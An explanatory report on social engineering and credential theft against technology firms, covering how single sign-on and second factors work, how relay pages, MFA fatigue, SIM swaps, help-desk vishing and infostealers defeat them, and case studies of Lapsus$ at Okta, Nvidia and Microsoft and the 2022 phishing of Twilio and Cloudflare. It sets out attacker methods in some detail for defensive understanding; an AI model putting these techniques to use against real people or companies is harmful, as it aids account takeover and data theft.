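# Social engineering of help desks and credential theft against technology firms, and what the cases imply for AI labs

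## How company sign-in works and where people can be deceived

Social engineering means getting into a system by deceiving the people who use or maintain it. An attacker might phone a company's help desk (the staff, often employed by a contractor, who restore employees' lost access) and pose as an employee, or lure an employee to a false sign-in page. In credential theft, a related method, the attacker steals or buys a password or other proof of identity and signs in as its owner. Neither method requires a software flaw. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with LAPSUS$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), a US government inquiry into a series of break-ins in 2021 and 2022, describes loosely organised attackers, some of them teenagers, who got into some of the best-defended companies in the world. Any software flaws they exploited were already public and had patches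 available.

Companies that develop AI have employees, contractors and help desks like any other technology firm, but some of what their sign-ins protect is different. The most important difference is the model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has a working copy of the model's trained values, and so of the model itself. An ordinary sign-in is the easiest place to see how an attacker might reach them by deceiving people.

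### One employee's sign-in

Suppose an employee, Ana, opens her company's code repository in a browser. The repository sends her browser to the company's identity provider, a service such as Okta or Microsoft Entra that checks who employees are for the company's other systems. There Ana enters her username and password, then provides a second factor, which may be a code, an approval on her phone or a touch on a hardware key. Requiring this in addition to the password is called multi-factor authentication (MFA). If both are right, the identity provider sends the repository a signed statement that this is Ana, and the repository lets her in. When she opens the payroll system an hour later, the identity provider confirms her identity without making her sign in again. This is called single sign-on because one sign-in opens many applications.

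After Ana signs in, her browser receives a session token, which it usually stores in a cookie and sends with each request so that she doesn't have to retype her password at every click. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the sign-in guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the less common name "session secret" and lists it alongside passwords and one-time codes. The token is commonly a bearer token, which means that anyone who holds it can act as Ana.

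These items vary widely in how useful they are to a thief. A password works until Ana changes it, but at an identity provider that requires MFA it gets the attacker only as far as the second step. A one-time code works for a single sign-in, and only within minutes. Under NIST's rules, a service may accept each code only once, and a code sent to a phone must expire within ten minutes. An approval on Ana's phone completes whichever sign-in triggered it, including one that the attacker started. The session token is the most useful, because it represents a sign-in that has already succeeded. It lets the thief in without a password or second factor until it expires or somebody revokes it. A token for the repository gives access only to the repository, while a token for the identity provider gives access to everything that Ana's single sign-on reaches.

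### Second factors and what defeats them

*Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), ranks second factors, and the Cyber Safety Review Board gives the same order. The table lists them from weakest to strongest. Three rows mention a relay page, a false sign-in page that passes what the victim types to the real site and keeps the resulting session token.

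| Second factor | What Ana does | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message or voice call | Types the code into the sign-in page | SIM swap, interception in the telephone network, relay page |
| Push approval | Taps "Accept" on her phone | Repeated requests, a mistaken tap, relay page |
| Code from an app or a hardware token | Types the code into the sign-in page | Relay page |
| FIDO2 key or passkey | Touches the key or unlocks her device | None of these |

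Text messages come last because they go to a phone number, and carriers routinely transfer numbers to new SIM cards for customers who have changed phones. In a SIM swap, the attacker has Ana's number transferred to his own card so that he receives her codes. He may persuade the carrier's staff to make the transfer. Lapsus$, the group at the centre of the Cyber Safety Review Board's inquiry, also took over the accounts of carriers' employees and contractors and made the swaps itself, using the carriers' customer-management tools. It offered as much as $20,000 a week for access to carriers that would let it do this. In one case it targeted the phones of FBI and Defense Department personnel, but failed because those accounts had extra protections.

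Attackers can also intercept codes sent by text message without deceiving anyone, by exploiting flaws in Signaling System 7, a protocol that telephone networks use to communicate with each other. CISA treats codes sent by text or voice as a last resort, though still better than a password alone. NIST classes the telephone network as its only "restricted" channel, which means that an organisation relying on it must offer users an alternative, tell them about the risk and have a plan for moving away from it.

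Push approval can fail through MFA fatigue, in which an attacker who already has Ana's password starts one sign-in after another until she accepts a request on her phone to make them stop. The Board heard that the requests sometimes came late at night. NIST no longer considers a bare approval acceptable and requires a step that ties it to the sign-in in progress, such as typing in a number from the sign-in page. The CISA fact sheet lists only repeated requests and user error as weaknesses of bare approval, and leaves out phishing. That seems to understate the risk, since NIST does not count the method as phishing-resistant and an attacker needs only one request if Ana believes that she is signing in.

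### Why a relay page captures a code but not a FIDO2 key

A code is only a number, and nothing in it records where Ana typed it. A relay page takes advantage of this as follows:

1. A text message, an email or a telephone call sends Ana to an address that resembles her company's sign-in page.
2. She types her username and password. The relay page passes both to the real identity provider, in the place where her browser should be.
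3. The identity provider finds the password correct and begins the second step. It sends a code or an approval request to Ana's phone. The message is genuine, and it arrives just when she expects it.
4. Ana types the code into the false page, which forwards it at once, or she taps "Accept".
5. The identity provider now has a correct password and a correct second factor, so it issues a session token to the connection that supplied them. That connection belongs to the attacker.

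The code expires quickly, but this does not help because the relay uses it within seconds. Replacing text messages with an app does not help either, because Ana still copies the app's code by hand. NIST therefore does not classify any method that requires a person to do this as "phishing-resistant."

A FIDO2 key works on another principle. When Ana registers it with the identity provider, the device generates a pair of cryptographic keys for that site: a private key, which stays with her, and a public key, which the site stores. At each sign-in the site sends a fresh random number, the challenge. Ana's device signs a reply with the private key, and the site verifies the signature with the public one. The protection comes from what else goes under the signature. In simplified form, following the account by WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software:

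signature = Sign(private key, [H(site's domain), status data, H(challenge, full web address)])

H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. The browser supplies the full web address from its own record of the open page, and code on the page cannot override it.

A relay page between Ana and the identity provider can fetch a genuine challenge and pass it to her browser. But the browser is at the false address, and W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard that browsers follow here, allows only web addresses that belong to the original site to use the credential. Ana's device therefore finds no credential for the false domain and signs nothing. Even if that check failed, the reply would carry the false address, and the identity provider would reject it. If the relay rewrote the address, the signature would no longer match. Even if Ana believes the message that brought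 her there, she has no usable reply to give away. This is what NIST means by phishing resistance, which must hold "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant".

Government smart cards also prevent relaying, but they use a different method. The card signs data unique to the encrypted connection between Ana's computer and the real site. A relay has a separate connection, so it cannot reuse the card's reply.

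A FIDO2 key protects only the moment of sign-in, so malware on Ana's laptop can still copy the session token afterwards. If her account also accepts text-message codes as a fallback, the attacker will ask for one of those instead. Passkeys use the same technique on a phone or laptop, but some of them copy the private key to the owner's other devices through a cloud service. NIST permits this at its lower and middle levels of assurance, but at the highest level the private key must stay in protected hardware.

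### Account recovery

If Ana loses her phone, she still has to work, so her company needs a way to replace a lost password or second factor. This procedure, called account recovery, is for people who cannot pass the checks described so far.

Under the NIST rules, an employee who wants to add another key to her account must first sign in, ordinarily at the strongest level the account supports. An employee who is recovering her account cannot do that, so she must instead use a code she saved in advance, a code sent to an address on file, the help of a trusted contact, or a fresh check of her identity. NIST also allows organisations to use other methods, including a conversation with a member of staff, such as a call to the help desk, provided that they have analysed the risk and documented it.

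Suppose the caller is not Ana but knows enough about her to sound plausible. If the help desk believes him, it resets her password and enrols his phone as her second factor. He then goes to the genuine sign-in page, enters the new password and approves the request on his phone, which the identity provider now lists as Ana's. Every technical check works as designed, and he doesn't have to steal any of her factors or defeat her FIDO2 key, which may be in her bag the whole time.

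Attackers routinely trick help desks into giving them access to employees' accounts. The July 2025 update to *Scattered Spider* (2023), an FBI and CISA advisory about one such group, reports that members call help desks, pose as employees, and persuade staff to reset passwords and move MFA to a device the attackers control. Once inside, they register their own second factors to keep their access. They also call employees, posing as the help desk, to get one-time codes. Both kinds of call are voice phishing, or vishing, which is deception by telephone to obtain credentials, an approval or a reset.

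NIST requires a notice to the account holder after every recovery, which gives the real Ana a chance to report the fraud, but the caller may already be reading her files by then. An account is therefore only as secure as the easiest way to replace its sign-in factors. At a help desk, that security depends on how staff verify the caller's identity.

### Infostealers and access brokers

An attacker can also buy stolen credentials instead of deceiving anyone. Many of these come from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and session tokens from a computer, usually for sale. The FBI and CISA say that Scattered Spider buys employees' and contractors' credentials on criminal marketplaces and also uses two infostealers itself, Raccoon Stealer and Vidar.

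A saved password may stay valid for years, but a buyer with only the password can't get past the second factor. A session token gets the buyer past every second factor in the table, including FIDO2 keys, for as long as the session lasts. NIST advises that bearer tokens should not remain valid after the application or device restarts, which would give a thief less time. Because this is a recommendation ("should") rather than a requirement ("shall"), a service can keep users signed in for longer and still conform.

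Other sellers, called initial access brokers, get a foothold in a company's network and sell it in online forums. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, they use almost any method that works, including infostealers, recruited insiders, guessable passwords on remote services and password lists from old breaches. Some of the groups the Board studied paid their brokers in cryptocurrency they had stolen or extorted from earlier victims. The Board estimated that starting such an attack costs a few thousand dollars, and found the method effective even against well-defended organisations.

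The trade in stolen passwords makes companies harder to defend, because one person may steal a password and another use it, and the theft may happen on a supplier's machine. The groups in the Board's review also bought access to outsourcing firms, whose staff can often get into many client companies' systems. Security software on employees' computers is the main defence against infostealers, but the Board found that even expensive software did little to protect identities against social engineering.

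### The names of the groups

The groups behind these attacks share members and use much the same techniques, although their names suggest separate gangs with fixed memberships. Lapsus$ chose its own name, published under it on Telegram, and had eight to ten known members as of April 2022. Analysts coined the name 0ktapus, which the security firm Group-IB used in August 2022 for a phishing campaign that sought Okta credentials. Analysts also coined Scattered Spider. The FBI and CISA give six other names for that group, including UNC3944, Octo Tempest, Muddled Libra and Oktapus, which the Cyber Safety Review Board had listed as a separate group. ShinyHunters is a name from the trade in stolen databases. Its users chose it themselves, and others can easily borrow a forum name. The Board heard conflicting views from experts on who was who, did not try to reconcile them, and studied the methods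 that the groups had in common.

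## Lapsus$ against Nvidia, Okta and Microsoft, 2021–2022

Lapsus$ publicised its own attacks, so outsiders know more about it than about most criminal groups. Its public Telegram channel had tens of thousands of followers, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. The group used the channel to post screenshots from inside its victims' networks, advertise for insiders and run polls on whom to attack next. It appeared under the name Lapsus$ in the second half of 2021 and operated mainly from the United Kingdom and Brazil. Its first targets were in South America and included Brazil's health ministry, where attackers deleted the national database of COVID-19 vaccinations in December 2021. Between January and March 2022 the group reached Okta through a supplier, then Nvidia, then Microsoft.

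Lapsus$ claimed to want only money, but researchers told the Board that notoriety, amusement and, in Brazil, opposition to the government's pandemic policies were also plausible motives.

The Board interviewed or wrote to nearly 40 organisations and individuals, and drew on about 130 public sources. It could not compel anyone to testify, and some companies known to have been attacked declined to take part. It left most victims unnamed, although readers can often identify them from the footnotes. It did not conclusively attribute any attack to Lapsus$, because the groups overlapped so much. The main evidence for the three intrusions below is therefore each company's own account, and each company had reasons to play down the damage.

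### Ways in, including paid insiders

In March 2022 Microsoft published a detailed account of the methods of Lapsus$, which it then called DEV-0537. The group used the Redline infostealer to steal passwords and session tokens, bought others on criminal forums, and searched public code repositories for credentials developers had left there. When a company required MFA, the group either reused a stolen session token or sent the employee approval requests, hoping they would eventually accept one. It also broke into employees' personal accounts, because people often use a personal address or phone number to recover a work account.

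In some attacks the group phoned the help desk only after breaking in, to gain access to a more powerful account. The caller sounded like a native English speaker and used details the group had gathered earlier, such as profile pictures. The caller could also answer standard recovery questions, such as the first street the employee lived on or their mother's maiden name. Strangers can often find these facts, so a correct answer is weak evidence of the caller's identity.

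Lapsus$ also paid insiders, whom it recruited through public advertisements. One that Microsoft reproduced began "We recruit employees/insider at the following!!!!" For a fee, the accomplice handed over his password and approved the MFA request, or installed software that let the group control his work computer remotely. Some insiders carried out the group's instructions themselves. The $20,000 a week that Lapsus$ offered for SIM swaps was the highest rate, and a researcher told the Board that some phone-shop employees made swaps for as little as $500 to $1,000. Phone-shop jobs pay badly, employers do little vetting, and some of the staff are minors.

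A bribed employee can get an attacker past even a FIDO2 key. The employee touches the key at the genuine site, the identity provider accepts the sign-in, and he lets the attacker use his computer. Awareness training does not help, because he knows what he is doing. The company can still limit what each account can reach and watch for unusual behaviour. Microsoft compared the detection this requires to programmes against dishonest staff, but with much less time to react. Microsoft found cases where recruited employees had let the group in, but neither it nor the Board gives a number, so the adverts' success rate is unknown.

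Once inside, the attackers mostly looked for credentials that employees had stored carelessly. The Board's examples include administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet, cloud access keys in Slack messages and passwords written into a script on a shared drive. Signing in with these looked like ordinary work in the logs. The attackers also exploited known software flaws. One security company estimated that 40 to 60 percent of Lapsus$'s intrusions involved exploiting Active Directory, the Microsoft system in which many companies keep their lists of users and computers.

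After copying what they wanted, the attackers often deleted systems, apparently to set off the victim's emergency procedures. They then joined the emergency calls. Microsoft believed that the attackers learned from these calls how much the victim knew and gained an opening for extortion. In one case the Board describes, Lapsus$ took over a shared screen during such a call and deleted the company's resources while its staff watched.

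### Okta, January 2022

Okta is an identity provider, so an attacker with broad control over its systems could in principle sign in at thousands of companies. The attackers got as far as a support contractor's computer. The contractor worked for Sykes, a subsidiary of the outsourcing firm Sitel, which supplied Okta with customer support engineers and owned and managed their machines.

According to a timeline published on 23 March 2022 (Okta, 2022), Okta's first warning was an alert from its own monitoring, which its security team received at 23:18 UTC on 20 January. Someone in a new location had added a password as a new sign-in factor to a Sitel engineer's Okta account. The engineer did not accept the resulting MFA request, so the attempt failed. Within seventy minutes of the alert, Okta had ended the engineer's sessions and suspended the account.

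The attacker had another route to the same tools. He had been in Sitel's network since 16 January and gained control of a support engineer's computer through Remote Desktop Protocol, a Windows feature for operating one computer from another. The engineer had already signed in to Okta on that machine, so the attacker needed neither a password nor a second factor. Okta's chief security officer compared it to leaving a laptop open in a coffee shop and having a stranger sit down at the keyboard. He did not explain how the attacker had entered Sitel's network.

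The attacker could use the engineer's computer to open SuperUser, an application that Okta had built for its support staff to perform basic tasks in customers' tenants. A tenant is the part of Okta's service that holds one customer's users and settings. Okta (2022) said in its first statement, on the morning of 22 March, that support engineers could not create or delete users or download customers' databases. They could see lists of users and help reset passwords and second factors, but they could not see the passwords.

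Those resets were the main danger, as they are when an attacker deceives a help desk. The Board concluded that the attacker's real target was Okta's customers, whom it was trying to reach through Sitel and then Okta.

Okta's account of the damage changed several times after Lapsus$ posted its screenshots on 22 March. That morning the company wrote that its service "has not been breached" and that customers didn't need to do anything. By the evening it had added that the attacker might have viewed or acted on the data of about 2.5 percent of its customers. The next day it put the number at 366. In April, Okta (2022) reduced it to two in *Okta Concludes its Investigation Into the January 2022 Compromise*.

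The figures differ because Okta counted different things. In March it knew that the attacker had been in Sitel's network for five days, but not which customers he had reached. It therefore went through more than 125,000 log entries and counted every customer whose tenant any Sitel employee had opened during those days, presumably in most cases for ordinary support work. The resulting figure of 366 was an upper limit.

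For the April figure, an outside forensic firm hired by Okta worked out what the attacker himself had done. He had controlled one workstation for 25 consecutive minutes on 21 January, during which he opened two customers' tenants in SuperUser and looked at some information in other applications, including Slack and the issue tracker Jira. He did not manage to change any settings, reset any password or second factor, or sign in directly to any Okta account. Okta paid for this investigation, but the customers it had originally counted could check at least part of the finding, because they received the forensic report and had logs of what Sitel's staff had done in their tenants. Okta did not say when the 25 minutes began, so it is unclear whether the attacker's access ended because Okta suspended the engineer's account at 00:28 UTC that day.

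Customers did not learn any of this for two months. Okta passed its evidence to Sitel on 21 January, and Sitel's investigators worked until the end of February. Okta received a summary without the screenshots on 17 March, and the full report on 22 March, about nine hours after Lapsus$ published the screenshots. Okta conceded that it should have acted faster on the summary. But it had depended on Sitel to investigate, because the compromised computer belonged to Sitel.

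Okta addressed that dependence by ending its contract with Sitel and taking over the management of every outside device that connects to its support tools. Other support contractors would have to sign in to all their workplace applications through Okta's own product. The company also reduced what support engineers can see and made their use of the support tool more visible in customers' logs. Attackers still got into Okta's support system in 2023 by a different route.

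### Nvidia, February 2022

Nvidia designs graphics processors, which people use for video games, cryptocurrency mining and training AI models. The company confirmed that attackers had compromised some of its IT resources on 23 February, SecurityWeek reported. It said it had then strengthened its network, hired incident responders and informed the police. Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident* quoted a spokesperson's statement that the intruder had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information and had begun to leak them. The company said it had found no ransomware and expected no disruption to its business. The spokesperson did not answer when CyberScoop asked about a newspaper report that the attack had partly shut down operations for two days.

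Nvidia's statement gave no quantities. According to SecurityWeek's *Credentials of 71,000 NVIDIA Employees Leaked Following Cyberattack*, the attackers probably took the email addresses and passwords of more than 71,000 employees, which then circulated among criminals. In an entry that its footnotes tie to Nvidia, the Board's report records the attackers' claim to have taken a terabyte of data, of which they released about 150 gigabytes. The company's phrase "proprietary information" does not specify source code, but the group's demands imply that the attackers had some.

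Those demands changed over the following days. Lapsus$ first wanted Nvidia to issue an update removing a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its products, and threatened to publish confidential data if it refused. When that failed, the group offered to sell a way around the limit for $1 million and a share of the proceeds. On 1 March, according to Vumetric's *Nvidia’s Stolen Code-Signing Certs Used to Sign Malware* (2022), it demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source, and threatened to publish them itself if Nvidia did not. Drivers are the programs an operating system uses to control hardware such as a graphics card, so the threat made sense only if Lapsus$ had their source code or wanted Nvidia to believe it did.

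Nobody has shown that the group made money from Nvidia. The FBI told the Board that it had found no evidence of any victim paying Lapsus$ a ransom, though it could not rule out secret payments. Other experts said that some victims had paid.

The most lasting damage to outsiders came from two leaked Nvidia code-signing certificates. A software company signs its programs with such a certificate and the matching private key. The signature lets a computer check who published a program and that nobody has altered it since. Anyone who obtains both the certificate and the key can sign their own programs in the company's name. Within days of the leak, researchers found malicious programs carrying Nvidia's signature on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files people upload. These included backdoors and Mimikatz, a tool for extracting passwords from Windows computers, according to a report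 by the journalist Lawrence Abrams. The pseudonymous writer Dissent (2022) relayed the report on DataBreaches.Net in *Malware now using stolen NVIDIA code signing certificates*.

NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2022) says the two certificates expired in September 2014 and July 2018, but warns that criminals might use them anyway. Attackers could still use the signatures to get Windows to load malicious drivers. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* judged that expiry made the leak only slightly less serious. Drivers run with high privileges, which makes them useful for switching off a computer's defences. The Board describes attackers who did this with a malicious driver signed using certificates stolen from another, unnamed victim.

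In its statements, Nvidia did not explain whether the attackers got in by deceiving an employee or the help desk, bribing an insider, buying a password, or stealing a session token. The stolen employee credentials do not show how they entered, because the attackers were already inside Nvidia's systems when they took them. The Board's list of methods does not help either, since the Board rarely connects a method with a particular victim. The case is therefore weak evidence about which safeguard would have kept the attackers out, though it is good evidence of what thieves can do with a chip designer's secrets.

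### Microsoft, March 2022

Microsoft reported its own intrusion in the same post that described the group's methods. Lapsus$ had claimed to have taken source code, and it offered about 37 gigabytes for download, covering more than 250 projects. Microsoft confirmed that the attackers had used a single compromised account with limited access to take portions of source code, but that they had not reached any customer's code or data.

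Lapsus$ may have lost its access by boasting. Microsoft was already investigating the account, based on threat intelligence, when the group announced the break-in. The announcement made the investigation more urgent, and Microsoft's staff interrupted the attackers mid-operation. The Board believes that attackers in this class of intrusion sometimes gave up more valuable data for speed, and it cites this episode as a case where a public claim ended a theft. Most intruders don't announce themselves, so other companies can't count on such a warning.

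Microsoft said only that the tactics used to compromise the account matched its general description of the group's methods. That description covers purchased passwords, stolen tokens, approval requests, SIM swaps and paid insiders, so it does little to show which method the group used.

Microsoft also argued that the theft did not increase anyone's risk, because the company "does not rely on the secrecy of code as a security measure". The principle is sound. A well-designed system should stay secure even when an attacker knows exactly how it works, as long as he lacks the keys. In the sign-in described earlier, for example, an attacker who reads all of the identity provider's source code still cannot produce the signature of Ana's FIDO2 key.

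However, publishing code is harmless to security only if the code contains no passwords or other secrets, and no undiscovered flaws that become easier to find once outsiders can read it. Microsoft's own post reports that Lapsus$ searched its victims' code repositories for such secrets, which it would hardly have done if it had never found any. Microsoft did not discuss whether the portions of its code that Lapsus$ took contained secrets or undiscovered flaws. Its argument also does not cover Nvidia's signing certificates, which prove identity only while nobody else holds the private keys. Model weights raise a different problem because the copied file is itself the valuable product.

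### Which targets resisted

The Board found that most organisations were not prepared to prevent these attacks, although most of them improved their security quickly afterwards. Other organisations either repelled the attackers completely or recovered fast, with little lasting effect on their business.

Strong sign-in was one thing the more resilient companies had in common. FIDO2 keys held up best, and some companies were helped by "number matching", where the user approves a sign-in by confirming a number from the sign-in page. The Board also counts companies that used authenticator apps or hardware tokens among the more resilient. That fits the heavy use of SIM swaps in these attacks, which intercept codes sent by text message, although the Board records that some attackers also used relay pages, which defeat app codes too.

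Resilient companies also noticed suspicious account activity early, which helped both Okta and Microsoft, though to different degrees. An alert led Okta to suspend an account within 70 minutes, but it did not reveal the use of a machine on which an engineer had already signed in. Other companies had rehearsed what to do after a break-in. The most useful preparation was a separate communication channel where responders could talk without the attackers listening or interrupting.

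The weakest arrangements often came from efforts to save money. Companies that let employees work on their own computers gave attackers a way in through personal devices and accounts. Some had never assessed the risks posed by their outsourcing firms, even though those firms had access to sensitive systems. Their contracts seldom specified who was responsible for preventing or responding to an attack, and companies that kept their contractors after an attack found it hard to check that the contractors met the required standard.

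Several victims then tightened the procedures the attackers had exploited. One stopped using text-message codes throughout the company and gave employees a way to report approval requests they hadn't started. Another began verifying employees by video before resetting their second factor. Others shortened login sessions or allowed access to internal systems only from company-managed computers.

These findings are plausible and agree with how the sign-in methods work, but they are not measurements. The Board spoke mainly to organisations that had volunteered, and it did not publish how many attacks each type of company had faced. It also could not separate the effect of one safeguard from another, since a company with FIDO2 keys probably also has better monitoring and more experienced staff. The Board notes that even well-defended companies fell victim, so its findings support these measures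 as ways to reduce risk, not as guarantees.

### The arrests and the case of Arion Kurtaj

On 24 March 2022, two days after the Okta screenshots appeared, the City of London Police announced seven arrests in connection with Lapsus$. News reports described all seven as teenagers. Five days later, the group announced on Telegram that it was "back from vacation" and posted a sample of newly stolen data with administrators' credentials. Police charged two juveniles on 1 April. In October, Brazilian police arrested another suspected member.

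By then the group had carried out its last known attacks, including the intrusion at Uber, in September 2022. The FBI thought the arrests probably explained the decline in the group's activity. The Board called the timing noteworthy but could not rule out that members had joined other groups or taken a new name.

The main court case concerned Arion Kurtaj, a teenager from Oxford, and a 17-year-old whom the press could not name for legal reasons. According to The Independent, prosecutors accused both of hacking Nvidia and then threatening to release its intellectual property unless it paid. The trial lasted seven weeks. Bloomberg Law's *‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ Hacker Put in Secure Hospital by UK Judge* (2023) reports that it ended in August 2023 with findings against both over attacks on Nvidia and on EE, the mobile network of the British telecoms company BT. The court tied the Nvidia attack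 to specific defendants, which the Board had not done in its report a month earlier.

Kurtaj was not strictly convicted, although Bloomberg Law describes both defendants that way. The Record's *Autistic teen behind spate of Lapsus$ hacks sentenced to indefinite hospital stay* explains that psychiatrists had judged him unfit to stand trial because of severe autism. The jury therefore decided only whether he had committed the acts, not whether he was guilty. It found that he had, and that he had also hacked Uber, the financial firm Revolut and Rockstar Games, developer of *Grand Theft Auto*.

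The Rockstar attack is the best known of these because of the circumstances in which Kurtaj carried it out. He was on bail for the Nvidia and EE attacks and living under police protection in a Travelodge hotel, according to Communications of the ACM's *Autistic Teen/Elite Cybercriminal Sentenced to Life in a Secure Hospital*. The authorities had taken his laptop and forbidden him to use the internet, so he used an Amazon Fire Stick, a small video-streaming device, connected to the television in his room. He then threatened to publish the source code of the unreleased game. His use of such basic equipment fits the Board's wider finding that these attacks depended more on access and deception than on advanced tools.

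On 21 December 2023 the court sentenced both. The City of London Police (2023) announced that the 17-year-old received a youth rehabilitation order, with 18 months of supervision, for fraud, blackmail and computer offences. The judge gave Kurtaj a restricted hospital order without a time limit, so he will stay in a secure hospital for life unless doctors decide that he is no longer a danger. The judge considered him a high risk to the public because he had the skill and desire to commit more such crimes. *Lapsus$: GTA 6 hacker Arion Kurtaj sentenced to secure hospital*, a BBC report reposted by Dissent (2023), put the cost of the gang's attacks to the firms at nearly $10 million.

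## The same phishing texts at Twilio and Cloudflare, August 2022

In August 2022, Twilio and Cloudflare described a phishing attack from the previous month in much more detail than Nvidia and Microsoft had given about the attacks on them. Twilio sends text messages and makes phone calls on behalf of other companies' software, and many of those messages are one-time sign-in codes. Cloudflare protects websites and company networks from attack. Employees of both companies had received texts that led to false sign-in pages. The attackers reached customer data at Twilio. They also obtained three Cloudflare employees' passwords but could not sign in with them.

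### The texts and the false pages

The messages to Twilio's employees claimed to come from its IT department, according to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022). They typically said that the employee's password had expired or their schedule had changed, and included a sign-in link. The web addresses contained words such as "Twilio", "Okta" and "SSO", short for single sign-on. Twilio and Cloudflare both used Okta as their identity provider, and each company's employees saw a copy of their company's Okta sign-in page.

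The phishing page asked for a username and password, then for a one-time code. Cloudflare (2022) found that the page immediately sent whatever the victim typed to the attackers through the messaging service Telegram. An attacker then presumably had to enter the password and code by hand on the company's real sign-in page, whereas a relay page does this automatically. The security firm Group-IB, which obtained a copy of the software behind the pages, concluded that the attackers had probably been watching continuously for new victims.

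After the victim entered a code, the page downloaded AnyDesk, a legitimate program for controlling a computer remotely. Cloudflare thought the attackers were trying to control the victim's machine. Group-IB was less sure why the page downloaded the program, because the attackers had sent the link to mobile phones. It suspected that they had set up their software badly and might be inexperienced.

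Twilio and Cloudflare both called the attack sophisticated, while Group-IB wrote of "low-skill methods". A company that has just lost data has a reason to call an attack sophisticated, but these attackers had certainly prepared well. They knew which phone numbers belonged to which employees, and sent some texts to employees' relatives. Group-IB noticed that the campaign had started with telephone companies and thought some of the numbers might have come from them. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* (Scatter Swine is Okta's name for the attackers) gives commercial data services as the likelier source. The attackers also phoned people at the companies they targeted, posing as support staff, to find out how sign-in worked there.

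### Cloudflare on 20 July

At least 76 Cloudflare employees received a text on their personal or work phones in less than a minute. The attackers sent more than 100 messages in all, including some to employees' relatives. Cloudflare watches for newly registered web addresses that use its name, but the attackers had registered the one in the texts so recently that it had not yet appeared in the published list of new registrations. Cloudflare's timeline shows that both the attackers and the company moved quickly.

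| Time on 20 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:13 | The attackers register the false web address |
| 22:50 | Employees begin reporting the texts to the security team |
| 22:52 | The team confirms that company devices can no longer open the address |
| 22:58 | The team warns all employees by chat and email |
| 23:26 | The hosting company takes the false page down |
| 23:37 | The team resets the stolen passwords |

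Three employees had entered their usernames and passwords. Cloudflare's logs show that the attackers tried to sign in with the correct passwords but failed at the second factor. Cloudflare gives every employee a FIDO2 key, which works only on the genuine site, and requires it for every application. The company does not use typed codes, so the employees had none to give away. None of them reached the AnyDesk download, so the attack did not test Cloudflare's claim that its security software would have blocked the installation.

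### Twilio from June to August

Twilio had also been breached earlier, on 29 June, when a caller persuaded an employee to give up their credentials. The intruder saw some customers' contact information, and Twilio cut off the access within 12 hours. Twilio later concluded that the people behind the texts were probably responsible for this breach too.

In mid-July the attackers sent hundreds of texts to current and former Twilio employees. Twilio asked phone carriers to stop the messages and hosting companies to take down the phishing pages, but the attackers kept switching carriers and hosts. Some employees entered their credentials, though Twilio did not say how many. The attackers used the credentials to open internal administrative tools that displayed customer information. Twilio discovered the access on 4 August and announced it on 7 August.

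In that announcement, Twilio said it had revoked access to the compromised employee accounts. However, its final report dates the last intruder activity to 9 August, so the first revocations evidently did not end the intrusion. Twilio did not explain why. The attackers may have held accounts that Twilio had not yet identified, or they may have phished more employees in the meantime, since they were still sending messages on 10 August.

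Twilio's count of affected customers rose from about 125 on 10 August to 163 two weeks later and 209 in the final report of 27 October, out of more than 270,000 customers. It rose because Twilio started with the customers it had already confirmed and added more as it found them. Okta's count after the Lapsus$ intrusion had fallen because Okta started from an upper limit. A company's first figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the company says whether it is an upper limit or a count of the cases confirmed so far.

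The attackers also got into the accounts of 93 users of Authy, a Twilio app that generates one-time codes, and registered extra devices to those accounts, which might have let them see the owners' codes. Twilio found no evidence that the attackers obtained customers' passwords or the keys that customers' software uses to connect to Twilio.

### Signal and Okta as Twilio's customers

Twilio's total of 209 customers understates how many people the break-in exposed, because a single customer may be a company with millions of users. One such customer was Signal, an encrypted messaging app that used Twilio to text verification codes to people registering their phone numbers.

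According to *Twilio Incident*, Signal's notice to its users, the attackers had entered Twilio's customer support console. For about 1,900 Signal users, they could have learned that the user's phone number had a Signal account or seen the code for registering it. With that code, they could move the account to their own phone. They specifically searched for three numbers, and one of those users reported that somebody had re-registered their account.

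An attacker who took over an account could send and receive messages under the victim's number, but could not read earlier conversations, because these are stored on the user's phone and Signal keeps no copy. The attacker also needed the user's Signal PIN to see contact lists and profiles. Registration lock, an optional setting that requires the PIN to register a number again, would have prevented the takeover. Signal disconnected all 1,900 accounts from every device and asked their owners to register again, completing the process by 16 August.

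Okta, another customer, used Twilio to send sign-in codes to employees of companies that had chosen text messages as their second factor. The attackers searched the Twilio console for 38 phone numbers, nearly all connected with one organisation, which Okta did not name. Okta believes the attackers already had these people's passwords from earlier phishing. They entered a password to make Okta send a code, then looked up the code in Twilio's console before it expired five minutes later.

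The attackers could read text-message codes at the company that sent them, without taking over an employee's phone number through a SIM swap or getting the employee to type the code into a false page. Okta found that they had used this technique successfully on one account, apparently as a test. The account was unrelated to their main target, and Okta did not say whether they had succeeded against that target.

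The console listed Okta's 50 most recent messages by default, so the attackers also saw numbers and codes they had not searched for. Okta found no sign that they used any of these. It moved its texts to a different supplier after hearing from Twilio on 8 August.

### The 0ktapus campaign

Group-IB began investigating on 26 July, when a client asked about phishing aimed at its own staff. The firm searched for other sites that used an image from the phishing pages and found 169 false web addresses. It then found a copy of the attackers' software on VirusTotal, apparently because one of them had used the service to check a download link for malware. The software's settings included the Telegram channel that received the stolen credentials. Group-IB found the suspected real name of one of the channel's administrators and gave its findings to the police.

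The stolen data went back to March 2022. It contained 9,931 sets of user credentials, 5,441 of which included a one-time code. Group-IB identified 136 organisations, 114 of them in the United States according to its press release, *0ktapus campaign*. Most sold IT services, software or cloud services.

These figures show how many people fell for the phishing pages, not how many companies the attackers got into. The press release describes all the accounts as compromised and names Cloudflare among the victims, although nobody got into Cloudflare's systems. But the number of organisations may be too low, because about two-thirds of the records had no company email address and Group-IB could not tell where those people worked.

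Nearly half of the victims entered a password but no code. Some may have become suspicious when the page asked for one, and others, like the three at Cloudflare, had no code to enter. The rest entered both, which suggests that most people who are fooled into typing a password on a false page will also enter a code.

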